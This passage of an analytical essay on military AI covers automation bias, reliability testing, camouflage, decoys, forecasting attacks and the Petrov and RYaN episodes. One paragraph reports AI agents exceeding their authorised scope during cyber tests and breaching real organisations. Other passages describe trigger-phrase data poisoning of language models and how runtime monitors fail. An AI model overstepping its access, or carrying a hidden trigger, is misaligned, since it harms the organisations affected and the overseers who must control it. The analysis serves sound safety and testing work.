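Ten days later another battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the screens showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but gave no order to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so the launchers fired once they were ready. The officer had the authority to stop the launch but had not understood what the order would do.

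The Patriots also engaged nine Iraqi missiles, so two of the eleven targets they attacked were friendly. The Defense Science Board pointed out that friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles, with coalition aircraft flying about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms. Nearly a third of all its missile alarms would then have been wrong, and a crew that trusted every alarm would often have fired on friendly aircraft.

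Experiments suggest that such trust extends beyond Patriot crews. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues (1998) put airline pilots in a simulator and showed them a false message that an engine was on fire. The other instruments were normal, but all the pilots shut the engine down. Many later remembered seeing further signs of fire that had never appeared.

The largest relevant study is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), in which Horowitz (the former Pentagon official) and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. The people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty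 of the task and participants' confidence also affected their answers. A short introductory course could therefore make an officer trust AI more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) found much larger effects in two experiments with 558 people. Participants saw brief images of possible targets, decided whether to attack, and then heard a robot's opinion. They didn't know that the opinion was random. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their decisions 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in the other. Someone who is right 70% of the time at first and gives way in two-thirds of disagreements with a random adviser would end up right only 57% of the time.

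This result also weakens the case for a popular remedy, having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Holbrook's participants did this and still changed their minds. Recording the first answer is still useful, because a log of reversals shows how much the machine influences reviewers.

These experiments measure a real tendency, but they are weak evidence of how strong it is in a targeting cell. Neither Horowitz and Kahn nor Holbrook's team tested people trained for the work, and pressing a key in a survey carries no risk of killing anyone. Training could reduce the bias, while fatigue and an impatient commander could make it worse. Küsters, in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, writes that time pressure, automation bias, opaque systems and inexperience make human control an illusion, which is a stronger claim than the experiments support. A better test would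 give serving officers realistic files, vary the machine's accuracy and the time allowed, and count how many wrong strikes they approve.

### The case against approving every target

Requiring a person to approve each target would defeat the purpose of some weapons. Some tanks carry active protection systems that detect anti-tank rockets and fire at them automatically. A rocket travelling at 200 metres a second reaches a tank 200 metres away in one second, which is too fast for the crew to approve the shot. The targets are projectiles with nobody on board, though soldiers near the tank may still be in danger. The ICRC notes that armies already use these systems with a person able to suspend them. A commander exercises the control that matters by switching the system on when rockets are likely and off when infantry are close.

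Jamming is a less convincing reason to let software choose targets. A weapon that needs approval at the last moment is useless once its link fails, but lock-on solves much of that problem while a person still picks the target.

A more general objection is that people make terrible mistakes without AI too. They get tired, frightened or angry, and they sometimes break the law on purpose. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that a robot need not put its own survival first. A soldier who sees a man reach into his coat may shoot in self-defence, whereas a robot could wait to see what the man takes out.

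Engineers can also build in limits that hold however angry the operator is. They could program the munition to ignore signals from within 500 metres of a hospital, to attack only once, and to crash in open ground after two hours. Mark Roorda similarly argues that commanders remain in control without approving each strike if they follow a proper targeting procedure and send the weapon only where it will behave as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who discuss his argument, agree that control can work at a distance, but they doubt that present procedures ensure commanders understand the weapon.

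The argument from human error depends on comparing people and machines fairly. A careful example of either will look better than a bad example of the other, such as a panicking soldier or a badly trained classifier. Commanders also don't have to choose between the two, since they can build the limits into the weapon and still require a person to approve the target when there is time.

### Dignity, responsibility and repeated errors

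Defenders of human approval reply that more than accuracy is at stake. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) argues that people should weigh the worth of a human life before they use force, and that requiring human control protects human dignity. A machine that can match a person to a profile still can't appreciate what that person stands to lose.

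An artillery shell can't appreciate this either, and gunners often fire at people they never see, but someone decided to shell that position and could have considered who was there. With a weapon that searches for people, no one may ever have thought about the person it kills. The dignity argument is therefore strongest against weapons that select human beings. It is weaker against munitions that select radars, although radars often have crews, who would also be killed.

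Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) raises the problem of responsibility. If a weapon does something nobody could have predicted, it seems unfair to punish the commander, and punishing the machine makes no sense. The idea of tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice answers part of this problem. A drunk driver may be unable to steer at the moment of the crash but is still responsible for choosing to drink. In the same way, a commander who launches a weapon knowing that its behaviour is unpredictable is responsible for taking that risk.

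Responsibility is harder to assign when the manufacturer or a test report has misled the commander. It may lie with the people who knew about the fault, but criminal courts usually require knowledge or intent, and in a large project no single person may have had either. The operator can end up with the blame because they are the easiest person to find. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. Requiring an officer to approve every target could produce more of these cases if the officer has no time to think. Without the other conditions of control, this approval gives investigators someone to blame but does not protect the people in the target area.

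Unpredictability may be the most practical reason to keep a person involved, because copies of the same software share the same faults. Suppose each of 100 human crews has an independent 1% chance of attacking the wrong target. On average one crew will do so, and it is almost impossible that all 100 will. Now suppose 100 munitions run the same program, which has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes them all attack the wrong target. The average is still one wrong strike, but there is a 1% chance of 100. An operator who launches them one at a time and checks each result could stop after the first mistake.

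## How reliability is tested, and why test results may not hold in battle

An operator who launches munitions one at a time finds out about a flaw they all share after the first wrong strike. Testers try to find such flaws before anyone launches the weapon, and to estimate how often it will fail. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system will perform as intended for a stated time under stated conditions, so a figure measured under one set of conditions may not hold under another. A munition that finds 99% of radars on a dry test range may find far fewer in a rainy town where crews keep switching their radars off.

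Accuracy, robustness and predictability are different properties. Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a particular set of tests. Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change, and predictability is how well people can tell beforehand when the system will fail. Suppose two detectors each recognise 90% of the trucks in a test. The first misses every truck in snow and no others, while the second misses one truck in ten at random. They are equally accurate. The first is less robust to snow, but its failures are more predictable, so a commander can avoid them by not using it in snow, a kind of precaution that isn't available for the second.

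### Three thousand clean trials

Suppose a munition fails with probability *p* in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After a clean run, testers ask how large *p* could be while still leaving a 5% chance of that result:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, and *n* is large, the upper limit on its failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore show only that the rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. The documentation for the Python package *reliability* gives the exact number as 2,995. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700. At ten trials a day, the testing takes about 300 days even if nothing fails.

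*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that an operation is safe because nothing has gone wrong. The rule also applies to air defence. If a Patriot battery's software had classified 3,000 friendly aircraft correctly in tests, its error rate could still have been almost 1 in 1,000. At that rate, it would have mistaken friendly aircraft for missiles on about 41 of the 41,000 coalition sorties over Iraq. Showing that it would make at most one such mistake on average over that many sorties would take 123,000 trials without an error.

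Testing alone can't confirm very low failure rates. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites US aviation regulators' target of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Proving that rate through test flights would take 3 billion hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Regulators therefore also examine how engineers designed and built the software. This examination tells them much less about a trained model, because nobody wrote the rules it follows.

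A test of 3,000 flights usually amounts to fewer than 3,000 independent trials. If testers make 100 flights at each of 30 sites, all the flights at one site share its terrain and much of its weather. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between results at the same site, a standard correction divides the number of flights by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9. The 3,000 flights then count as about 275 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to roughly 1.1%. Identical software can reduce the number of independent trials further. A hundred copies of a detector will normally return the same answer for the same image, so testing every copy on that image amounts to one trial.

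Separately written programs can fail on the same inputs too. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported a test of 27 versions of one program, which students at two universities had written independently from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would explain. A second supplier's detector is still a useful check, but an army can't rely on multiplying the two error rates to estimate how often both detectors will fail together.

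### Camouflage, decoys and an enemy who learns

The 3/*n* limit applies only if the conditions in use resemble those in the trials. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. It can be damaging even when it looks slight. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs.

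Camouflage is a larger shift. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues, most of them at the Dutch institute TNO, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. They then tested it on seven of those types, both uncovered and under foliage, netting or multi-spectral covers, which also make a vehicle harder to see in infrared. They scored the detector from 0 to 100, based on whether it labelled the vehicle correctly and how accurately it placed a box around it. They also tried adding altered images to the training set, some with black bars across the vehicle and others with camouflage painted on by one of two image-editing models, Flux and Qwen.

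| Training images | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncamouflaged only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| With black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| With Flux camouflage | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| With Qwen camouflage | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |

The original detector scored about 30 points lower on camouflaged vehicles, even though the photographs were taken close up from ground level and the vehicles were still clearly visible. It mainly struggled to tell similar vehicles apart. Detection would be harder from a drone, whose camera looks down at small shapes under trees. The exact size of the loss is less certain because the researchers tested one detector on 303 camouflaged images, which showed different scenes from the uncamouflaged ones. Training with Qwen's images recovered about 44%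 of the loss.

Camouflage can also target the software directly by acting as an adversarial input, meaning one designed to make a model fail. *VFACamou* (2026) describes a camouflage pattern meant to hide people from drones, optimised to match the surroundings and to defeat detectors from different heights and angles. The paper reports that the pattern significantly reduced detection rates on several widely used detectors. If such patterns also work on detectors their designers have never examined, an enemy could use them without knowing which detector a drone carries.

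An enemy's ability to choose the conditions undermines test statistics more than any single trick does. Fog occurs at its natural rate, but an enemy who discovers the 1% of test conditions in which a detector fails can recreate them, so the detector may fail almost every time in battle. For example, crews who learn that a tarpaulin over the turret defeats the drone will cover every turret.

Decoys can make a detector's results less reliable in battle than in testing, even if it treats each kind of object the same way. Suppose it marks 90% of real missile launchers and 60% of inflatable decoys as launchers. On a test range with 20 real launchers and no decoys, it marks 18 objects, all correctly. If the enemy adds 100 decoys, it marks 18 launchers and 60 decoys, so 77% of its detections are wrong.

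An enemy may also corrupt a model before the battle by planting false examples in its training data, which is called data poisoning. A large training set gives less protection than one might expect. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could make a language model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase, almost regardless of the model's size. An ordinary test would miss the flaw because the testers wouldn't know the phrase.

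Some shifts occur without any skill on the enemy's part. Mud on a lens or a cracked housing changes every image the camera takes, and a training set of clean pictures has no examples of such images.

Testers can't try every situation a system might face. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that weather, terrain, clutter, threats and friendly forces could combine into billions or trillions of situations. Twelve factors with six settings each give more than 2 billion. Fewer than a hundred well-chosen trials can cover every pair of settings, which catches many faults in ordinary software. But a trained model may fail only on some combination of five or six factors. Even a hundred trials without a failure can't show that the failure rate is below 3%. According to the department's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial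 Intelligence Enabled Systems*, comprehensive testing is a challenge for many AI components, and the methods for assessing them are still emerging.

### Updates and weapons that keep learning

Strictly speaking, every change to a model produces a new system with no test record. In Stein and colleagues' study, retraining with Qwen's images raised the score on foliage by 20 points, but the score on multi-spectral camouflage fell from 75.4 to 70.9. Part of that drop may be chance, since scores varied by several points between training runs. But a tester who looked only at the overall score would have approved the update without noticing the drop.

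If developers update a drone's software every week, nobody can run 3,000 field trials on each version. Freezing the software would let an enemy who has learned to defeat it keep doing so. As a compromise, testers can rerun a fixed set of tests on each new version, check the results for each category separately, and save the expensive field trials for large changes.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out such a compromise for operational testing. Testers must keep an independent set of data that developers never see, since developers could otherwise tune the model to the test. The set must include unfamiliar examples and should grow over time. Programme managers must decide in advance what will trigger retesting after a system enters service, and test organisations must support reverting to an earlier version if a new one performs badly. The manual concentrates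 on models trained on labelled examples and, as issued, doesn't apply to generative AI, so it gives no procedure for testing the language models that feed Maven.

A weapon that keeps learning after launch would be even harder to certify. The Department of Defense's guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. It might then avoid crossing a ploughed field. Any test of such a system provides "only a snapshot" of its performance. The system may drift away from the behaviour its users need. It may also overwrite rare but important lessons from its original training, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Copies that learn separately also stop being identical, so a test of one no longer applies to the others.

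Homeland Security News Wire's commentary adds that an enemy could deliberately distort what the weapon learns from. Both sources describe a future problem more than a present one. The guidebook notes that such learning isn't yet widespread, and the commentary says the drones at Chasiv Yar and Zaporizhzhia were not examples of it.

### What simulation can replace

A simulator can run a million engagements overnight, including ones that would be too dangerous to stage, such as a missile attack over a crowded city. If the software attacks an ambulance in the simulation, engineers can fix the fault before anyone builds a prototype.

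A million simulated trials without a failure put the failure rate in the simulator below about 3 in a million, but they don't measure how the simulator differs from the real world. The camouflage experiment included a small version of this problem. Flux's foliage and netting looked plausible, but training on Flux's images helped no more overall than training on crude black bars. The researchers could find this out only because they had real photographs of camouflaged vehicles to test on.

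Simulation reduces the number of field trials needed but does not replace them. Testers can stage the same few hundred engagements on a range and in the simulator, then compare the results case by case. If the results agree closely, testers have reason to trust the simulator in similar conditions, but much less reason to trust it on an enemy's new decoy, which nobody has measured or programmed into it.

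### Language models and agents

Failures are harder to count when the output is text. Suppose a model condenses intelligence reports into a page with 40 factual statements, and each statement has an independent 1% chance of being invented. About 33% of its pages will contain at least one invented fact, even though 99% of its statements are accurate. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that training and standard tests encourage invention because they reward lucky guesses and give no credit for answering "I don't know". Search tools that supply source documents help if somebody checks the summary against them.

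Inconsistency is a separate weakness, and a test that runs each task once can't detect it. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task. One set of tasks involved web browsing and handling files, and the other simulated customer service. Their measure of consistency for a task on which the agent succeeds with probability *p* is

(2*p* − 1)².

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64 and has only a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

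The researchers found low consistency in all the models. Accuracy had risen considerably over 24 months of releases, but overall reliability, a combined measure of consistency, robustness and predictability, had improved only slightly. Most models handled simulated technical faults well, but many did worse when the researchers simply rephrased the instructions. A staff officer who rewords a question might therefore get a different plan, which would matter far more in a nuclear crisis than in handling a customer's refund.

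An agent's stated confidence is an unreliable guide to which answers need checking. If a model attaches 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help identify the wrong answers. On the browsing tasks, the models' ability to tell their successes from their failures had not clearly improved, and in some of the newest models it had got worse. All these tasks were civilian, and the researchers didn't test deliberate attacks, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would perform against an enemy who plants misleading documents.

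Agents can also exceed their authority. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI linked a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to its own agents, which were taking a test of their cyber skills. That month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

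The July disclosures came from tests of hacking ability, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent planning supply convoys would exceed its orders. They are much stronger evidence that an agent can go beyond its intended task if its access allows it. Rabanser and colleagues found markedly fewer rule violations in the newest models, but left violations out of their overall reliability score because a good average can hide a rare disaster. An agent without the credentials to send orders can't send one, whatever text it produces, unless it finds a flaw in the software that enforces the limit.

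### What quantum processing would add

A quantum classifier would make some of these problems harder. Its score is an average over many runs, each with a random result. Suppose the score for "hostile" would settle at 0.52 with unlimited runs, and the threshold is 0.5. With 100 runs, random variation would put the measured score below the threshold about a third of the time, so the same aircraft could be classified as hostile on one occasion and not on the next. With 10,000 runs, the score would almost never fall below the threshold, but each decision would take 100 times as long.

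Repeating a quantum computation does not eliminate the effects of noise, because hardware errors can bias the average result, and that bias can change as the machine's settings drift. Sai and Buyya (2025) note in *Quantum Artificial Intelligence for Mission-Critical Systems* that noise has caused quantum classifiers to perform worse than well-tuned classical ones on several benchmarks.

He adds that investigators could find it harder to establish why a quantum system had labelled someone a combatant. After a wrong strike, engineers can freeze a classical model, inspect its logs and replay the scene. Measurement destroys a quantum computer's intermediate states, so there may be no full record of how it reached a particular output. He mentions early research suggesting that some quantum models could be easier to trace because their structure follows that of the problem, but this work is still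 experimental.

Investigators could still log the inputs, the quantum circuit and the measured results, then rerun the circuit many times to see whether the output was typical. Sai and Buyya propose treating a quantum component like any other safety-critical software. Engineers would keep a record of each version, check that the compiled circuit matches the intended one, and state how many runs are needed to limit the randomness. Their survey includes no experiments, so it does not show that these methods work.

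Engineers can also check a small quantum circuit by simulating it on an ordinary computer. For a general circuit of 50 qubits, the simulation may have to track about a million billion numbers, and each additional qubit doubles that total. The circuits easiest to check this way are therefore those an ordinary computer could run anyway.

### How much the remedies help

The Pentagon's guidebook lists 29 methods and which of 15 problems each can address, but not how much each method helps. Some of the benefits follow from arithmetic, and others rest mainly on engineers' judgement.

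Staged trials, in which a system moves from simulation to a test range and then to limited use, are a good way to catch bad systems early. A munition that fails 10% of the time has a 96% chance of failing at least once in 30 independent trials. Thirty trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%, so an army that goes straight from a successful demonstration to mass use skips the trials that would provide most of the evidence about reliability.

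Red teams, whose job is to make the system fail, look for the conditions an enemy would choose, which random trials could take years to find. But a red team that finds nothing may not have been good enough, like the experts who missed the weakness in the HAWK signature scheme. Independence also matters, because a manufacturer's own red team has less reason to expose flaws that would embarrass the company. The Pentagon sharply cut the staff of its independent operational test office in 2025.

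A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler program that watches the main one and can stop it. If a munition would wrongly attack in 1% of missions and the monitor catches 90% of those cases, the rate falls to 0.1%. If the monitor also stops 5% of sound missions, commanders may be tempted to switch it off. Monitors work best on limits that engineers can define exactly, such as a boundary, a time limit or a minimum height. Recognising that an image is unlike anything in the training data is much harder, and fog may cause the monitor and the detector to fail at the same time.

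Restricting where and when the system operates is probably the most dependable remedy, because it reduces the number of conditions testers have to cover. A detector for tanks in open desert by day needs far fewer trials than one for all terrain in all seasons. The restriction makes the weapon less useful and does not stop an enemy from bringing decoys into the desert, but it prevents many failures that nobody has foreseen.

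An assurance case brings the evidence together in a written argument. It might claim that the munition won't attack outside its permitted area, then list the navigation tests, the monitor and the assumptions behind that claim. One assumption could be that jamming never shifts the estimated position by more than 500 metres. Writing it down lets a reviewer challenge it specifically. There is little direct evidence that assurance cases reduce failures, and they can do harm if people treat them as paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Contractors had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe.

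## Acting on a forecast: warning, pre-emption and automatic response

The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case could inspect the aircraft. Software that forecasts attacks is harder to check, because the attacks it should predict almost never happen. Defence research bodies still expect a lot from such software.

In July 2020 Dstl, the British defence laboratory, announced that quantum technology could improve the "pace, precision and pre-emption" of commanders' decisions. It expected quantum annealers to run neural networks far faster than ordinary computers, and so to spot changes in images and data feeds sooner. Middleton, Till and Steele (2020) made the technical case more carefully in *Quantum Information Processing Landscape 2020* and wrote that benchmarking would "confirm or refute" the gains. In January 2023, Dstl's *Making better, faster decisions with quantum computing* claimed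 that quantum computers were already improving decisions. The evidence came from two planning tasks, placing communications equipment and allocating scarce resources, neither of which involved predicting an attack. In the second task, people tried to beat a hybrid quantum system, which does not show whether the system would outperform an ordinary solver.

American commands have been more explicit about prediction. IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Wants AI to Predict Events Before They Occur* describes 2021 tests of three AI tools meant to predict an adversary's moves days ahead, so that commanders could pre-empt them before any fighting. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit was seeking software to find "predictive threat behaviors" in data on space and missile threats. The unit wanted results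 within five seconds of the data arriving, and alerts that could feed automated systems.

Speed and precision help defenders respond to an attack they have already detected. Pre-emption also depends on knowing that an attack is coming, and more computing power does little to provide that knowledge.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an attack comes on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. A warning system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of other days. Over a million days there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is right is therefore

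99 ÷ (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%.

This system is 99.9% accurate, but to make its alarms right 90% of the time, engineers would have to cut false alarms to about one every 250 years. By the rule of three, they would then need almost 750 years of quiet days without a false alarm to show that they had succeeded.

If a crisis raises the chance of attack on a given day to one in 100, the same alarm is right more often, 91% of the time. But armies also disperse, exercise and raise their alert levels in a crisis, which can look like preparation for an attack. If that makes false alarms ten times as common, the figure falls to 50%.

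Rare events also provide little training data. Middleton and colleagues write that a neural network may need hundreds of thousands of training examples for an average problem and tens of millions for a hard one. There have been perhaps a few dozen surprise attacks between major powers, most of them with weapons that nobody uses any more, and no nuclear exchange. Ukraine's defence AI chief told Hunder that the system with more data, and a better understanding of it, will gain the advantage. That is plausible for drone raids, which happen almost every night. Prediction can also work on one person's habits, because daily movements produce thousands of examples, while a decision to start a war may produce only one. Business Standard's *The hyperwar is here* (2026) reports that Israel and the United States used hacked cameras, communications data and long-term analysis of behaviour to locate Iran's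 supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, before killing him.

An adversary can also fake the signs. In spring 1973 Israel raised its alert level because Egypt seemed to be preparing for war, and no war came. In October Egypt disguised its real preparations as an exercise, and Israel mobilised too late. In the example above, a country that stages one convincing exercise a year will cause 27 alarms for each real attack. NATO Allied Command Transformation warned in 2022 that rivals could also plant fabricated information in a warning system, which might spread faster than the correction.

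Faster computers can't supply more past attacks to train on or show whether a general means to use the tanks he has moved. Checking more often may also cause more false alarms. If a program ran every minute, and each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, it would raise at least one on 76% of days.

Warning is still possible. In early 2022, American and British intelligence correctly forecast Russia's invasion of Ukraine from months of evidence about Russian forces and plans. The two governments used the forecast to warn Ukraine, send it weapons and publish what they knew. They could have defended all of these actions if the forecast had been wrong.

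### RYaN, a Soviet attempt to forecast a nuclear attack

From 1981 the KGB's main objective was "not to miss" Western preparations for a nuclear strike, as its chairman, Yuri Andropov, put it in a secret speech published by the National Security Archive (2018). The resulting programme, RYaN (from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack"), combined a computer model with reports from intelligence officers abroad.

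*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that stayed secret for 25 years, describes the model. It held about 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. The model set American economic, military and political power at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. KGB analysts considered 60 safe and 40 critical, and by 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The board repeats a report that Moscow would attack within weeks if the score fell below 40. But the board found no evidence of contingency plans tied to the model, and it could not establish how much the scores influenced Soviet leaders.

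The score measured the decline of Soviet power relative to the United States. The KGB assumed that a much stronger United States would be tempted to strike, but the score was not evidence that anyone in Washington was planning an attack. A faster computer would have produced the same score sooner. The board suspected that Soviet leaders, most of whom had trained as engineers, found a numerical score especially convincing.

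Schaefer, Jones and Fischer's *Forecasting Nuclear War* uses East German files to describe the other half of RYaN, in which officers looked for signs of an attack and reported them. By the mid-1980s its catalogue listed 292 possible signs, including activity in the White House car park. An earlier set of instructions had told officers to check how much blood was in blood banks. Officers had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. Their reports alarmed headquarters, which then demanded more. The order to report doubtful information raised the false-alarm rate, and because every officer was following the same order, their reports were not independent pieces of evidence. The files contain no rule for how many signs would amount to a warning.

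In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Several of its features matched the catalogue, including new message formats and staff in protective suits. The Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The American officers in charge did not respond in kind. Because nobody had told them what the Soviet moves might mean, the board attributed their restraint to instinct.

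Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. The board thought the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger" without meaning to. Fischer, a retired CIA officer, thinks the Soviet leaders were nervous but not terrified, and points out that Andropov said privately in 1981 that the Americans were unwilling to start a war. There is fairly good evidence that RYaN added to Soviet fears, but much weaker evidence that it nearly started a war.

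### The false missile alarm of September 1983

Six weeks before Able Archer, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. According to armscontrol.ru, the satellites had picked up light reflected from clouds.

Physics Today reports that Petrov doubted the warning because he distrusted the satellite system, ground radar showed nothing unusual, and he expected a real American attack to begin with a barrage rather than five missiles. That expectation drew on knowledge about how wars start, which the satellite system didn't have, but it could have been wrong. Soviet leaders feared a small, sudden strike to kill them before they could respond, and such a strike might well have begun with a few missiles.

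The radar was a better safeguard. If two independent sensors each detect 99% of attacks and raise false alarms on 0.1% of other days, an alarm from both is right about 99% of the time, compared with 9% for a single sensor. But the radar could not detect missiles until minutes after the satellites did, so anyone who acted on the satellite alarm immediately would have lost the chance to check it against the radar.

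Petrov's report probably made a decision to launch less likely, but nobody knows what his superiors would have done without it, so the claim in many popular accounts that he prevented a nuclear war can't be confirmed. He could not have launched anything himself, and the American board believed that only two or three political leaders could authorise a launch. The warnings may also have gone to the General Staff automatically, whatever he decided.

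### How sure is sure enough

Whether a 9% chance justifies acting depends on the action. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is right, *B* the harm that acting on a true alarm would prevent, and *C* the harm from acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

At a probability of 9%, the benefit of acting has to be about ten times the harm. Calling crews back from leave easily meets this condition if it might save an airfield. Bombing a neighbouring country doesn't, because if the alarm were false, the strike would start the war it was meant to prevent.

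Unlike a strike, a reversible action such as recalling crews to their posts also lets commanders wait for a second sensor's reading and, if nothing happens, learn something about the forecast.

The American board similarly recommended that intelligence analysts give each explanation of Soviet behaviour a rough probability, and separately assess how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Analysts in 1984 could reasonably have thought the Soviet fear was probably propaganda and still advised against any exercise that might provoke a frightened government.

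### Preparing early

Forecasts work best for events that are common and inexpensive to prepare for. In predictive maintenance, sensors record an engine's vibration and temperature, software estimates the chance that a part will soon fail, and mechanics replace the part or send a spare to the right base. A large helicopter fleet has enough failures each year to train the software, and an error usually means replacing a part too soon. But the US Government Accountability Office found in 2022 that the armed services had made limited progress with predictive maintenance and did not consistently measure whether it worked.

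Demand for shells is harder to forecast, because an enemy offensive can change it overnight. Large preparations can also alarm the other side. Flying thousands of troops to Europe may be a sensible precaution, but RYaN's catalogue listed large transfers of American forces as a sign of attack.

Finding flaws in one's own software is probably the most promising form of early action. Indian Defense News' *India’s DRDO Develops Indigenous AI For Cyber Defence And Military Security* describes a language model that DRDO, India's defence research organisation, plans to build for this purpose. The model would have 30 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and run on a network with no outside connection. It would search programs for weaknesses, write code to prove that each one can be exploited, and suggest a repair to an analyst. In NDTV's *'Human Brain Would...': DRDO Chief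 On How AI Helps Defence Forces*, the DRDO official Chandrika Kaushik explains that foreign models might contain biases or hidden backdoors. Building the model in India reduces that risk, though training data from outside could still contain planted examples.

The proof step largely avoids the base-rate problem because analysts don't have to guess whether anybody intends to attack. If the model flags a flaw in a login page, they can run its code on a copy of the system and see whether it gets in. But attackers can use the same code if it leaks, and a bad repair can break a working system.

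DRDO's model is still a plan, but similar systems have performed well in a contest. In August 2025 DARPA held the final of a competition for AI systems that find and fix flaws in widely used software. The finalists found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $150 per task. They also found 18 genuine flaws that the organisers had not planted. Attackers can use the same methods, so defenders benefit only if they install repairs before someone exploits the flaws. Installing repairs in time may be impossible for a missile in a sealed container.

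### Responding automatically

Missile defence also depends on forecasts, but mostly of physical motion. Once a rocket's engine stops, its speed and direction largely determine where it will land. Israel's Iron Dome calculates the point of impact and usually ignores rockets heading for empty ground. Engineers can test these predictions thousands of times, and firing at a rocket that would have landed in a field wastes only an interceptor.

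The forecast becomes less reliable when software also has to identify the object. In 2003, the Patriot software misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile. Military Times reports that existing tools have difficulty distinguishing closely spaced objects. Faster software would help against a real missile, but it would also leave less time to notice that an object is not a missile.

Claims of success need similar care. In *Battlefield of the future*, Mehndiratta and Suryavanshi repeat an Indian ministry's statement that Akashteer, an automated air-defence control system, stopped every incoming projectile on 9 and 10 May 2025. A government at war has good reason to claim a perfect record. Even if the claim is true, it covers only missed projectiles and leaves out false alarms.

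In cyber defence, software can disconnect a computer that seems to be under attack within a fraction of a second, before an analyst could read the alert. The base-rate problem is severe here. In an example that the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson published in 2000, a system logs a million records a day, 20 of which belong to real intrusions. If a detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags one record in 1,000, it raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are right. If it wrongly flags one in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are right. Middleton and colleagues expected quantum computers to be very good at detecting intruders because they could process so much traffic, but speed wouldn't lower the share of harmless records that the detector flags.

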